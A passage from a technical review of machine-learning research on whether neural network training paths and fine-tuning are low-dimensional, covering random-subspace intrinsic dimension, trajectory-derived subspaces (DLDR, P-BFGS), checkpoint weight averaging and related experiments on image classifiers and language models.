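The curvature in the title is that of the loss surface around the path. To measure it, Xu takes a training step on one batch and then on another, repeats this in the opposite order, and compares the end points, which would coincide on a surface without curvature. In the runs that grokked, the difference grew to between 10 and 1,000 times that of the controls, and it grew before the network began to generalise. Almost all of the difference lay outside the leading directions of the path. This is partly to be expected, since any two dozen directions out of 290,000 would miss nearly all of a typical vector, so Xu compares them with random subspaces of the same size. The path's directions captured about two to three times as much of the difference as the random ones, which is still very little.

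A path can thus stay close to a line while the loss bends sharply on either side of it.

### Explained variance and performance

Another study by Xu, *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), allows a direct comparison of variance with accuracy. Xu trained transformers with 0.3 to 2.2 million weights on three arithmetic tasks at once. The first component held 90 to 97% of the variance, above the uncentred baseline of 81% and at least partly above the 89% for shrinking steps. Xu then rebuilt each trained network from a few components by adding to the starting weights only the part of the total change that lay along them. The output layers and embeddings kept their final values.

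Three components explained more than 96% of the variance in every case, but the accuracy of the networks rebuilt from them ranged from 57% to 99%. With five components, accuracy was at least 93% in every case. The last few percent of the variance therefore made the difference between a poor network and a good one in some runs but hardly mattered in others, and which runs these were can't be predicted from the variance figures.

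The study also illustrates that a path's dimension differs from the rank of the weight changes along it, because a single direction of the path can involve a full-rank change in every matrix. When Xu truncated the change in each weight matrix to its 64 leading singular directions, out of 128 or 256, accuracy fell to between 3% and 87%.

Small components also mattered in the 51-million-weight transformer. Its accuracy on the codeword task rose and fell during training, and Xu measured how the weights changed between each peak and the neighbouring trough. Only 4 to 10% of the squared length of these changes lay along the main direction. The rest was spread over at least ten dimensions, so a plot of the main direction alone would have left out most of what changed the model's behaviour on this task.

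If a few components explain no more of the variance than they would for a matching random walk, that can rule out a low-dimensional path. A share well above this baseline is evidence that the path moves mainly along certain directions, but not that training restricted to those directions would work.

### Fine-tuning of large language models

Most of the runs so far started from random weights. Few measurements exist for the fine-tuning of large language models, and those are hard to compare with a baseline.

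*Magistral* (2025), a report from the French company Mistral, applies centred PCA to the checkpoints of a 24-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems. The section headed "Reinforcement learning moves weights in low-dimensional space" mainly maps how the model behaves when its final weights are moved along the first two components. At each point on the map, the model answered 512 prompts 16 times each. In one direction the answers became longer and the reward rose, until the answers reached the length limit. A direction made up of noise would be unlikely to do that, so at least part of the plane spanned by these components seems to matter for the task. The section doesn't give the share of the path's variance that lies in this plane, and a random walk would have about 76% of its variance in its first two components.

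*PRISM* (2026) tracks how far the weights move from their starting point over 960 steps of reinforcement learning. In Nvidia's language model Nemotron-H, the attention weights had covered 80% of their final distance by step 400. A random walk with equal steps would have covered about 65% by then, because its distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. The training steps therefore probably shrank or partly cancelled each other later in the run. If they shrank, the proper baseline for a PCA of this run would be higher than the one for equal steps.

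In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight models with 1 to 7 billion weights on math problems, using LoRA with a rank of 16. They measured how far the singular directions of LoRA's added matrices turned after step 5. At small learning rates, these directions turned much faster in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, at the learning rates that worked best, the change to the weights spread more evenly over the 16 directions after about step 25, while in reinforcement learning it became more concentrated at every learning rate.

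Some turning is inevitable, because the change at step 5 consists of only five updates and later updates add to it. Still, the result is a reason not to extract a subspace from the first few steps, especially in reinforcement learning with a small learning rate. It does not determine the dimension of the path, since even a two-dimensional path can turn.

PCA of separately trained models has a very different baseline from PCA of a recorded path. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) applied PCA to 18 sets of LoRA weights from models trained to prefer either less harmless or less helpful answers. The first component held 20.6% of the variance and separated the two groups perfectly. Eighteen unrelated changes of equal size would have about 6% of the variance in each component, so 20.6% is a clear signal here, although even 60%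 would not be in a recorded path.

One can compare a fine-tuning path with random walks by running the same PCA on both, where the walks take steps of the same lengths as those between checkpoints but in random directions. Nobody seems to have published this test for the weights of a large language model during fine-tuning. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the paths of a few input vectors during an optimisation that compresses a text into them. For language models of up to 1.7 billion weights, the real paths needed 82 to 89% as many components as the random walks to reach 99% of the variance, so a random walk would have shown most of their apparent simplicity.

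## Experiments with random subspaces

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues use training in random subspaces to measure how many dimensions a network needs to come close to its fully trained performance. They draw P at random, train only z, and repeat the run with more dimensions until the network scores at least 90% as high as it does after full training. This number of dimensions is the intrinsic dimension, or d90. If full training reaches 85% accuracy, d90 is the smallest d that reaches 76.5%.

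They first tried to match full training exactly, but the dimension this required varied too much to be useful. It could be nearly as high as the number of weights when the baseline was very well tuned, and much lower when the restriction improved accuracy a little by limiting overfitting. Requiring only 90% of the baseline's performance gave more stable numbers, though a user may care about the last 10%.

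Their main results were these:

| Task | Network | Weights | d90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | LeNet, convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST with random labels | fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | SqueezeNet, convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |
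| Balancing a pole | fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Playing Pong from the screen | convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

For the first network, 750 dimensions are 0.4% of the weights. One can store the trained network as two random seeds and 750 numbers, which takes about 3 kilobytes instead of 793.

The row with random labels is a useful control because it shows that the method does not find a small number of dimensions for every problem. Nobody can predict a random label for a new image, so the score is accuracy on the training images, whose labels the network can only memorise. Memorising them took 190,000 dimensions, or 3.8 for each of the 50,000 images. ImageNet also needed many dimensions. With 500,000, which is 40% of the number of weights, SqueezeNet reached an accuracy of 34.3%, compared with 55.5% for full training.

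On MNIST, d90 hardly depended on network size. Across 20 fully connected networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues conclude that each extra weight adds a dimension to the set of solutions. In their toy problem with ten sums, doubling each group from 100 weights to 200 would likewise add dimensions only to the set of solutions, since there would still be ten sums to get right.

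A d90 of 750 would mean less if an ordinary network with 750 weights did just as well, so they trained 1,000 very small networks directly. Fully connected networks usually needed more weights than the subspace had dimensions to reach the same accuracy. The gap was smaller for convolutional networks, and sometimes close to zero.

### Why d90 is an upper bound

Random directions are a poor choice for any particular task. The straight line from θ0 to a fully trained network is a one-dimensional subspace that contains a good solution, so one direction is always enough once a solution is known. A random subspace needs enough dimensions to contain a good solution by chance. Anyone who knows something about the task in advance could hope to need a number of dimensions in between. It is therefore unsurprising if the random 32-dimensional subspaces that Zhang and colleagues use as a baseline for their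 extracted ones do badly.

The measured d90 can also be too high if training fails to find a solution that the subspace contains, for instance because of a badly chosen learning rate, and the experimenter then moves on to a larger d.

### Drawing new directions at every step

Gressmann, Eaton-Rosen and Luschi (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases*, found that using the same random subspace throughout training limits accuracy. Their method draws d new random directions at every step, computes the gradient along them and updates the weights. They trained ResNet8, which has 78,330 weights, on CIFAR-10. The network reached an accuracy of 58.35% with 7,982 fixed directions, 70.26% with 7,982 redrawn directions and 83.84% with full training. Even 1,018 redrawn directions did better than 7,982 fixed ones, reaching 62.44%. Gressmann and colleagues got the 58.35%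 by rerunning the method of Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, but Li, Tan and colleagues list it as the original paper's result.

Neither method reached 75.5%, which is 90% of the full score. The d90 of this network in this set-up is therefore above 7,982, which is more than a tenth of its weights.

The gain from redrawing doesn't show that a small subspace contains a good solution, because the directions drawn over many steps can together span the whole weight space. Ten draws of 7,982 directions total more than the network's 78,330 weights, so after about ten steps the weights can have moved in every dimension. In the most extreme run, Gressmann and colleagues trained a network of 122,570 weights with only two directions per step. After 2.5 million steps it reached 48.2% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training of the same length. Describing that run takes 5 million coordinates, about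 40 times the number of weights.

They also trained a network normally and then switched to random directions. If the network was more accurate than training in random directions alone could make it, its accuracy fell to the level that such training reaches. Because the weights left a better solution, the shortfall of random directions seems to come from noisy steps rather than a lack of reachable solutions. But they did not adjust the learning rate at the switch, which may account for part of the fall.

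### Pretrained language models

All these networks started from random weights. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) measured d90 with a pretrained model as θ0. The experiments used the base and large versions of BERT and its successor RoBERTa on the paraphrase dataset MRPC and on QQP, a similar dataset of about 363,000 question pairs.

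Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer (2021) could not store the projection matrix P because it was far too large for a graphics processor's memory. They put the size of a dense P for RoBERTa-Large with d = 1,000 at 1.42 terabytes. The conference version of their paper also calculates it as 330 million weights times 1,000 columns times 4 bytes, or 1.32 terabytes.

Instead they used the Fastfood transform, which Le and colleagues introduced in 2013 and Li, Farkhoor and colleagues had already applied to ImageNet. It replaces the random matrix by a product of simple ones:

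M = HGΠHB

To apply M to z, one pads z with zeros until its length is a power of two, say 1,024. B flips the signs of randomly chosen entries. H, a Hadamard matrix containing only 1 and −1, then turns the entries into sums and differences of one another. For example, it turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). Longer lists take several rounds of this operation on pairs. For 1,024 entries, ten rounds of 1,024 additions or subtractions replace about a million multiplications. Π then shuffles the results, G multiplies each by its own random number from a normal distribution, and H mixes them again to give 1,024 outputs. RoBERTa-Large needs about 320,000 repetitions, each with new random draws, to get one output per weight.

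The Fastfood transform behaves much like multiplication by a dense random matrix, but it needs memory proportional to D instead of D times d. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues timed one forward and backward pass through the projection with D at 60 million weights and d at 1% of D. Fastfood took 0.8 seconds. A dense matrix did not fit in memory, so they estimated its time by extrapolation, at 4,400 seconds.

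Fastfood's directions are not completely independent, which could distort the measurement. *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks* (2026) compared Fastfood with dense matrices, and with versions of both with exactly perpendicular columns, on a network that predicts how strongly materials resist compression. All four came within 10% of full training once d reached 10% of the number of weights. This coarse check on one network showed no sign of a problem.

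Aghajanyan and colleagues also tried a variant that they call structure-aware intrinsic dimension, or SAID. It multiplies the change to each layer i by a trained scale λ_i:

θ_i = θ0,i + λ_i (Pz)_i

The scales let training concentrate the change in the layers that matter most for the task. They count toward the d free parameters to keep the comparison fair, so in a model with m layers, z has length d − m. The version without scales is called direct intrinsic dimension, or DID. Only DID is a random subspace in the strict sense, because SAID, the version with scales, multiplies trained numbers by each other. The weights it can reach therefore form a curved set, as with LoRA.

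A pretrained model also needs a new classification head, the layers that turn its internal representation into a label, and these start from random weights. Aghajanyan and colleagues put the head through the same projection as all the other weights, so d is the total number of free parameters. If they had trained the head separately, even the simplest one for RoBERTa-Large, a single layer from 1,024 features to two labels, would have added 2,050 free parameters.

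For each model and task they trained with 100 values of d between 10 and 10,000, trying four learning rates each time. The resulting d90 values were:

| Model | MRPC, SAID | MRPC, DID | QQP, SAID | QQP, DID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

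On MRPC, BERT-Base thus needed 0.0015% as many free parameters as it has weights, and RoBERTa-Large needed only 207. QQP has about a hundred times as many examples as MRPC, but its d90 was at most five times as high, and for RoBERTa-Base it was the same under SAID. These numbers are small for a language task, given that recognising digits from random weights took 750 dimensions, and pretraining is the likely reason.

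### The effect of pretraining and of size

To test this explanation, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained their own RoBERTa-Base for 200,000 steps and measured its d90 on six tasks every 10,000 steps. The d90 of each task kept falling as pretraining went on, although pretraining never used the tasks' data. Easy tasks, such as telling positive from negative reviews, had a lower d90 than hard ones throughout. The target for each checkpoint was based on full fine-tuning of that same checkpoint. A falling target cannot explain the trend, because the models with a lower d90 were generally more accurate.

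The result also illustrates that d90 depends on the starting point as well as the task. Fort and Scherlis (2019) had already reached a similar conclusion in *The Goldilocks Zone* for small image classifiers with random starting weights. They found that accuracy in a random subspace depends on whether the subspace passes through a shell of points at suitable distances from the origin.

Larger models tended to have a lower d90 as well. Aghajanyan and colleagues measured it on MRPC for 18 published models, from families including BERT, T5 and ALBERT, of which T5-3B was the largest. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so size may not be the only cause of the trend. The researchers would have preferred to vary only the size, but lacked the resources to pretrain so many models. On MNIST, extra weights left d90 about the same, whereas in pretrained models they seem to reduce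 it.

### A bound on the error on new examples

A model with few free parameters has less room to fit its training examples by luck. Aghajanyan and colleagues use this idea, which Arora and colleagues (2018) had developed for compressed networks, to derive a bound:

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + O(√(d/m))

Here m is the number of training examples. The total number of weights D does not appear.

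A simplified version of the argument shows where the square root comes from. Suppose that each of the d numbers in z can take r different values. There are then r^d possible models. For any one of them, the probability that its training error falls short of its true error by ε or more is at most exp(−2mε²), a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that this happens to any of the models is at most r^d times as high. Setting that to 5% and solving for ε gives

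ε = √((d ln r + ln 20) / 2m)

With 32-bit numbers, ln r is about 22. For RoBERTa-Large on QQP, with 774 free parameters and 363,000 examples, ε is 0.15, so the error on new pairs is probably no more than 15 percentage points above the training error. On MRPC, with 207 free parameters and 3,700 examples, ε is 0.79. This bound is useless, since random guessing between two labels gives an error of 50%. Storing the numbers less precisely would tighten the bound, but it is weakest on small datasets like MRPC, where the success of fine-tuning is most puzzling.

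The argument works only if the training examples are independent draws from the same source as the new ones, and if θ0 and P are fixed before anyone looks at the training examples. A random P meets the second condition, but one extracted from a training run on the same examples does not, so the bound does not hold in this form.

The bound's most important limitation is that it covers only models trained inside the subspace. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge this, but add in passing that experiments seem to confirm that ordinary gradient descent also works in such a low-dimensional space. Their experiments cannot confirm this, because they did not examine the path of ordinary fine-tuning. The bound therefore does not explain why full fine-tuning generalises well.

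### Why a random subspace misses the path

Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, include a formula that makes the gap plain. Take any fixed point at a distance R from θ0. On average, its squared distance from a random d-dimensional subspace through θ0 is

R²(1 − d/D)

For d = 207 and the 330 million weights of RoBERTa-Large, the nearest point of the subspace is 99.99997% as far from the fully fine-tuned model as θ0 is. The same holds for every checkpoint of full fine-tuning. The subspace therefore contains almost none of the movement of full fine-tuning, and training inside it finds a different solution. So d90 could have been 207 whether full fine-tuning followed a straight line or moved through thousands of dimensions.

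The shape of the loss matters instead. Near a minimum, the loss rises steeply in some directions and barely in others, and a subspace only has to come close to the minimum in the steep ones. Cheng and colleagues derive a formula that predicts the required dimension from the curvature in each direction and the displacement between the start and the minimum. They tested it on simulated losses for which they knew both. With 4,096 weights and curvatures that fell off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, half of the random 14-dimensional subspaces contained a good enough point. With 1,024 weights and a slower decline of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, reaching half took 686 dimensions. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of both results. Turning the displacement towards the steepest direction while keeping its length fixed changed the required dimension by a factor of up to 37. Like the calculation by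 Larsen and colleagues, the formula does not use the training path.

This evidence supports claim (b), that a small subspace contains a good solution, for a range of image classifiers and for language models on simple classification tasks. It is not evidence for or against claim (a), that the training path lies close to such a subspace.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have published a d90 measured with random directions across all the weights of a current language model. For their language model, Cheng and colleagues used bert-tiny, which has 4.4 million weights, and froze its embeddings, so the random directions could change only 413,314 weights.

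Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, avoided random projections because they are hard to optimise in larger models. Instead, they looked for the smallest LoRA that reached a common level of training accuracy. They trained Gemma-3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The 4-billion-weight model needed 1.49 million free parameters to learn from solutions written as short programs. To learn to give the answer without any working, it needed 5.2 billion, which is more than the model has weights because a full-rank LoRA stores two large matrices for each one it changes. These numbers are not comparable with d90, because LoRA learns its directions during training and the threshold was not 90% of each run's own full score. They do show how much the number of parameters needed depends on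 the form of the training answers, even when the problems stay the same.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with far fewer parameters, using TinyLoRA, a method that can shrink a LoRA to a single free parameter. Reinforcement learning on 13 parameters brought a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion weights to 91% on GSM8K, a final accuracy that includes whatever the model could do beforehand. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to do as well.

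## Training image classifiers inside subspaces taken from their own training runs

Li, Tan and colleagues' method, Dynamic Linear Dimensionality Reduction (DLDR), takes its directions from a recorded training run of the same network on the same images instead of drawing them at random. With 15 to 120 such directions, they roughly match ordinary training. Their networks start from random weights, so these experiments are not fine-tuning, but fine-tuning inside a trajectory subspace follows the same steps.

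### From checkpoints to directions

1. Train the network normally for part of its usual schedule and save t checkpoints, for instance one after each epoch (a pass through the training data).
2. Subtract the average checkpoint from each of them.
3. Compute the inner product of every pair of centred checkpoints, which gives a t-by-t matrix G.
4. Find the d largest eigenvalues of G and their eigenvectors.
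5. Mix the centred checkpoints in the proportions that each eigenvector gives, and scale the result to length 1. These d mixtures are the columns of P.
6. Return to the starting weights θ0 and train only the d coordinates.

Steps 3 to 5 avoid building a matrix with D rows and D columns. If W is the matrix whose t columns are the centred checkpoints, the principal directions are the eigenvectors of that large matrix, WWᵀ. The small matrix is G = WᵀW. Suppose that v is an eigenvector of G, so that WᵀWv = λv. Multiplying both sides by W gives

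WWᵀ(Wv) = λ(Wv)

so Wv is an eigenvector of the large matrix, with the same eigenvalue.

Take a network with six weights and three checkpoints: (0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4), (2, 8, 5, 5, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 10, 10, 4, 4). Their average is (4, 6, 5, 5, 3, 3), and the centred checkpoints are (−4, −6, −5, −5, 1, 1), (−2, 2, 0, 0, −2, −2) and (6, 4, 5, 5, 1, 1). The inner products form this matrix:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
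|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | −8 | −96 |
| 2 | −8 | 16 | −8 |
| 3 | −96 | −8 | 104 |

One eigenvector is (−1, 0, 1), with eigenvalue 200. Using its entries as weights on the centred checkpoints gives the third minus the first, which is (10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 0), or (½, ½, ½, ½, 0, 0) at length 1. Another eigenvector is (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalue 24, which gives the direction (½, −½, 0, 0, ½, ½). The remaining eigenvalue is 0 because centring removes one dimension. The two directions account for 89% and 11% of the variance, and finding them didn't require forming the 6-by-6 matrix.

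With 50 checkpoints, G has 2,500 entries, whatever the size of the network. The amount of computation is proportional to t³ + t²D, where the second term is by far the larger. Li, Tan and colleagues call this computation negligible next to training. Some of the same researchers later reported timings for a bigger case in *Trainable Weight Averaging* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Extracting 40 directions from 300 checkpoints of ResNet-50 took 460 seconds, while a single epoch of training took 1,638 seconds on one graphics processor. Memory is the tighter limit. Fifty checkpoints of VGG11, which has 28.5 million weights, take up 5.7 gigabytes, and 40 directions, which must be available at every training step, take up 4.6 gigabytes.

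### Accuracy in 15 to 120 dimensions

The first test used ResNet8, the network of 78,330 weights that reached 58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained in 7,982 fixed random directions. Li, Tan and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each of 30 epochs, extracted 15 directions from the checkpoints, and trained again within those directions, using the same starting weights, learning rate and batch size. The network reached 85.18%, compared with 83.84% for training all the weights.

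They then trained eleven larger networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, always with 40 coordinates. They recorded the first 50 or 100 epochs of a 200-epoch run and trained in the subspace for 20 epochs. These are eight of the eleven:

| Network | Weights | Full training, 200 epochs | 40 coordinates, 50 epochs recorded | 40 coordinates, 100 epochs recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
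| SqueezeNet | 0.78 million | 70.68% | 70.06% | 71.29% |
| ShuffleNetv2 | 1.3 million | 72.44% | 71.88% | 73.24% |
| MobileNet | 3.3 million | 68.40% | 67.35% | 68.06% |
| GoogLeNet | 6.2 million | 77.27% | 76.08% | 77.23% |
| DenseNet121 | 7.0 million | 77.40% | 75.32% | 77.26% |
| Xception | 21.0 million | 75.83% | 75.87% | 75.90% |
| VGG11 | 28.5 million | 68.75% | 69.03% | 70.05% |
| Inceptionv4 | 41.3 million | 73.09% | 71.14% | 71.99% |

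With 100 recorded epochs, every network in the table comes within about one percentage point of full training, and four do better than full training. The number of weights makes no visible difference. With 50 recorded epochs, six of the eight networks do worse than full training, DenseNet121 by two points. MobileNet and Inceptionv4 needed an epoch of ordinary training before subspace training worked, so their subspaces did not start at the random initial weights.

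On ImageNet, Li, Tan and colleagues took 120 directions from the first 60 epochs of a 90-epoch run of ResNet18. Four epochs of training in the subspace they span gave 69.72% accuracy, compared with 69.79% for the full run.

### A quasi-Newton method on forty numbers

Most of these results come from an optimiser that would be impractical on the full set of weights. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss. Newton's method also uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to take long steps where the loss is nearly flat and short ones where it curves sharply. The Hessian has 73 billion entries for ResNet20's 270,000 weights, but only 1,600 for 40 coordinates.

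Computing even those 1,600 is awkward, so Li, Tan and colleagues estimate them with BFGS, a classic quasi-Newton method, which they run inside the subspace and call P-BFGS. It maintains an estimate B of the inverse of the Hessian and corrects it after every step. If s is the change in the coordinates and y the resulting change in the projected gradient, the new estimate is

B′ = (I − ρsyᵀ) B (I − ρysᵀ) + ρssᵀ, with ρ = 1/(yᵀs)

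Multiplying B′ by y gives exactly s, so the estimate always agrees with the latest observation of how the slope responds to a step. With a single coordinate, B′ = s/y. For example, if moving from 1 to 0.9 lowers the slope from 10 to 9, then B′ is 0.1 and the next step is −0.1 × 9 = −0.9. That step lands on 0, which is the minimum if the loss is a parabola. P-BFGS tries the full step first and keeps multiplying it by 0.55 until the loss falls by at least 40% of the decrease predicted from the slope, so it needs no learning-rate schedule.

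On CIFAR-10, P-BFGS brought ResNet20 to its 150-epoch accuracy in about ten epochs. The total time, most of it spent on recording, was about 65% of ordinary training time. This fits a recording of 80 epochs, which is 53% of a 150-epoch run. Even if subspace training took no time, a recording of that length would limit the saving to 47%, so any large further saving has to come from a shorter recording. Stopping the recording after 50 epochs gave 91.13% accuracy, compared with 91.72% for 80 epochs and 91.55% for full training.

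A variant called P⁺-BFGS adds an ordinary gradient step in the directions outside the subspace. This changed ResNet20's accuracy by −0.24 to +0.15 points, and Li, Tan and colleagues conclude that the 40 directions already contain most of the training dynamics. However, the test was limited, because the steps outside the subspace used a tenth of ordinary training's initial learning rate and lasted only 20 epochs.

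### Whether the subspace already contains the answer

The directions come from a run that was learning the same task, so training inside the subspace may only recover what that run found. In the example with six weights, starting from the first checkpoint and moving 20 units along the first direction gives (10, 10, 10, 10, 4, 4), which is the last checkpoint. If the starting weights are among the checkpoints and P keeps all t − 1 directions, every checkpoint lies exactly in the subspace. The supplement to the conference version of *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2022), a later application by some of the same researchers, mentions saving the starting weights so that training can restart from them.

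ResNet8's 30 checkpoints span at most 29 dimensions, and DLDR kept 15. Dropping the rest changes little, since even a random walk with 30 positions would have about 97% of its variance in its first 15 components. Training in these 15 dimensions therefore takes place close to the recorded path, whether or not the path has any special structure.

Larsen and colleagues independently built what they call lottery subspaces from the steps of a full training run, and they say openly that these subspaces use information from training in the full space. Even 4 to 16 steps of normal training before drawing random directions reduced the number of directions needed to train the network to a high accuracy.

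Li, Tan and colleagues reply that their networks soon overtake the recorded run. In one set of experiments, VGG11 had an accuracy of 58.38% when the recording stopped after 50 epochs and reached 68.72% when trained in the subspace. ResNet32 went from 58.18% to 68.57%. No checkpoint was that accurate, so training in the subspace must have found weights that the recorded run had not reached.

That rules out a return to the best checkpoint, but much of the margin comes from stopping the recording before the learning rate dropped. In these runs the learning rate stays at 0.1 until epoch 150, then drops to 0.01. Before the drop, the weights take large, noisy steps and bounce around a good region without settling. ResNet32 reached 58.18% after 50 epochs, 58.98% after 100, and 68.40% after full training. Ordinary training therefore also gains most of the ten points by which the subspace beats the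 recording. The fair comparison is with the finished run, where the subspace is ahead or behind by a point or two.

### Averages of checkpoints

A simpler way to get a good network out of bouncing checkpoints is to average their weights. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) calls this stochastic weight averaging (SWA). Ten extra epochs with SWA raised a pretrained ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.15% to 76.97%. In another run, a large classifier was trained on CIFAR-100 with a learning rate that never dropped. The individual checkpoints from epoch 140 to epoch 300 stayed at about 65% accuracy, but the average of their weights scored 81.7%, close to the 80.8% the same network reaches with a normal schedule.

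Izmailov and colleagues explain this by the geometry of noise in many dimensions. Suppose each checkpoint is the centre of the good region plus random noise. In millions of dimensions, the noise vectors all have nearly the same length R, so almost no checkpoint is near the centre. But the noise vectors are also nearly perpendicular to one another, so averaging n checkpoints shrinks the noise to about R/√n. The average of 50 checkpoints is about seven times closer to the centre than any one of them. If the loss rises with the square of the distance, its excess over the minimum is about 50 times smaller.

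The average of the checkpoints also lies in the subspace. In the example with six weights, it is the point with coordinates 10 and −2. A network that starts at a poor random point can therefore perform much better than every recorded checkpoint by moving towards their average, so the overtaking that Li, Tan and colleagues offer as their reply is to be expected. They recognise this possibility, suggesting that the advantage over ordinary training on ResNet8 may come from removing noise, but leave it for further study.

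The noise model illustrates the difference between claims (a) and (b). Its 50 checkpoints spread evenly over 49 dimensions, so the path is as high-dimensional as 50 points can be, and PCA finds no leading directions. But the subspace through the checkpoints contains an excellent solution. Good accuracy in a trajectory subspace is strong evidence that the subspace contains a good solution, but almost no evidence that the path was low-dimensional.

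### Learning the weights of the average

*Trainable Weight Averaging* (TWA), by Li, Huang and colleagues, makes the link to averaging explicit. Every principal direction is a mixture of checkpoints (step 5 of the procedure), so training the coordinates adjusts each checkpoint's share in a weighted average. TWA trains these shares instead of fixing them all at 1/t, as SWA does. TWA also skips PCA and uses the centred checkpoints as the directions, each scaled to length 1, which cuts the extraction time for ResNet-50 from 460 seconds to 6. These directions are not perpendicular, but this hardly affected the results. Projecting the gradient made each epoch about 3% slower.

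They compared learned shares with equal ones on ImageNet, using 300 checkpoints from the first 60 epochs of ResNet-50's 90-epoch schedule:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal average of epochs 0 to 60 | 67.66% |
| Equal average of epochs 20 to 60 | 72.12% |
| Equal average of epochs 40 to 60 | 75.08% |
| Equal average of epochs 50 to 60 | 75.34% |
| Learned shares, epochs 0 to 60, plus 2 epochs to train them | 75.90% |
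| Full training, 90 epochs | 75.82% |

An equal average over the whole recording performs poorly because it includes the nearly untrained networks of the first epochs. Averaging only the last ten epochs closes most of the gap: the result is 0.56 points behind the learned shares and 0.48 behind a run that lasts 30 epochs longer. Averaging thus seems to explain most of what training in the subspace achieves here, and the learned shares account for the last half point. Learning the shares also means the user doesn't have to guess which epochs to average.

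On CIFAR-100, averaging the checkpoints from VGG16's first 100 epochs with learned shares gave 74.24% accuracy. Averaging them all equally gave 69.18%, and training for the full 200 epochs gave 72.72%. Li, Huang and colleagues did not publish the equivalent of the table above for VGG16, so it is unclear how much of the five-point gap between learned and equal shares an equal average of only the later checkpoints would have closed.

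### Less room to overfit

Li, Tan and colleagues also tested how well the subspace protects against overfitting, by giving a large fraction of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. If 80% of the images get a random label out of ten, 28% of the images in each class still have the correct label, because some random labels are right by chance, and each wrong label appears on only 8%. A network can still learn the correct classes from these labels, but one with enough free parameters will also memorise the wrong labels. Ordinary training ended at 38.6% accuracy on clean test images. Its best epoch reached 63.6%, but one could only pick that epoch by looking at the test results. Training with 20 coordinates ended at 68.6% without early stopping, 30 or 40 coordinates gave nearly the same result, and 10 gave 65.0%. With 90% random labels, training in the subspace still reached just over 50%,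 compared with 24.8% at the end of ordinary training.

The subspace's advantage over the end of ordinary training comes from having few free parameters. For comparison, memorising random labels took 190,000 dimensions in the experiments with random subspaces. The subspace's smaller advantage over the best epoch could again come from averaging.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Subspace Adversarial Training*, applied DLDR to a more abrupt form of overfitting. Adversarial training makes a classifier robust by training it on images with small changes chosen to fool it. In a faster version, which computes each change in a single gradient step, accuracy on images altered by stronger attacks can drop to zero within one epoch. Li, Wu and colleagues recorded 131 checkpoints before this collapse, extracted 80 directions from them, returned to the starting weights and trained for 40 epochs in the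 subspace those directions span. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked images was 39.95% at the best epoch of the ordinary run and 0% at the end. With subspace training it was 48.22% at the best epoch and 47.88% at the end, and the whole procedure took 1.0 hours instead of 1.6.

The timing of the recording matters, so they sampled only the period when the network was still learning useful features. It also matters which run is recorded. They ran the same low-compute training, with the same enlarged changes to the images, in two different subspaces. In a subspace from its own kind of run, the classifier resisted 51.46% of the attacks. In a subspace from a run with ten-step attacks, which take far more computation, it resisted 54.17%. The ten-step run itself never got above 50.79%. The two subspace runs differed only in their directions, so the directions carried over some of what the ten-step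 run had learned.

### Later uses

Li, Huang and colleagues extended trained averages to other kinds of network. On COCO, a dataset for locating objects in photographs, YOLOv3 reached a precision score of 63.55 after 200 recorded epochs and 5 epochs of training the shares, compared with 60.09 after 300 ordinary epochs. For English-to-German translation, the first 50,000 steps and 1,000 more for the shares gave a score of 20.80 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, compared with 20.54 after 100,000 ordinary steps. In both cases an equal average of all the checkpoints was worse than the last checkpoint alone, so learning the shares made a much bigger difference than on ImageNet.

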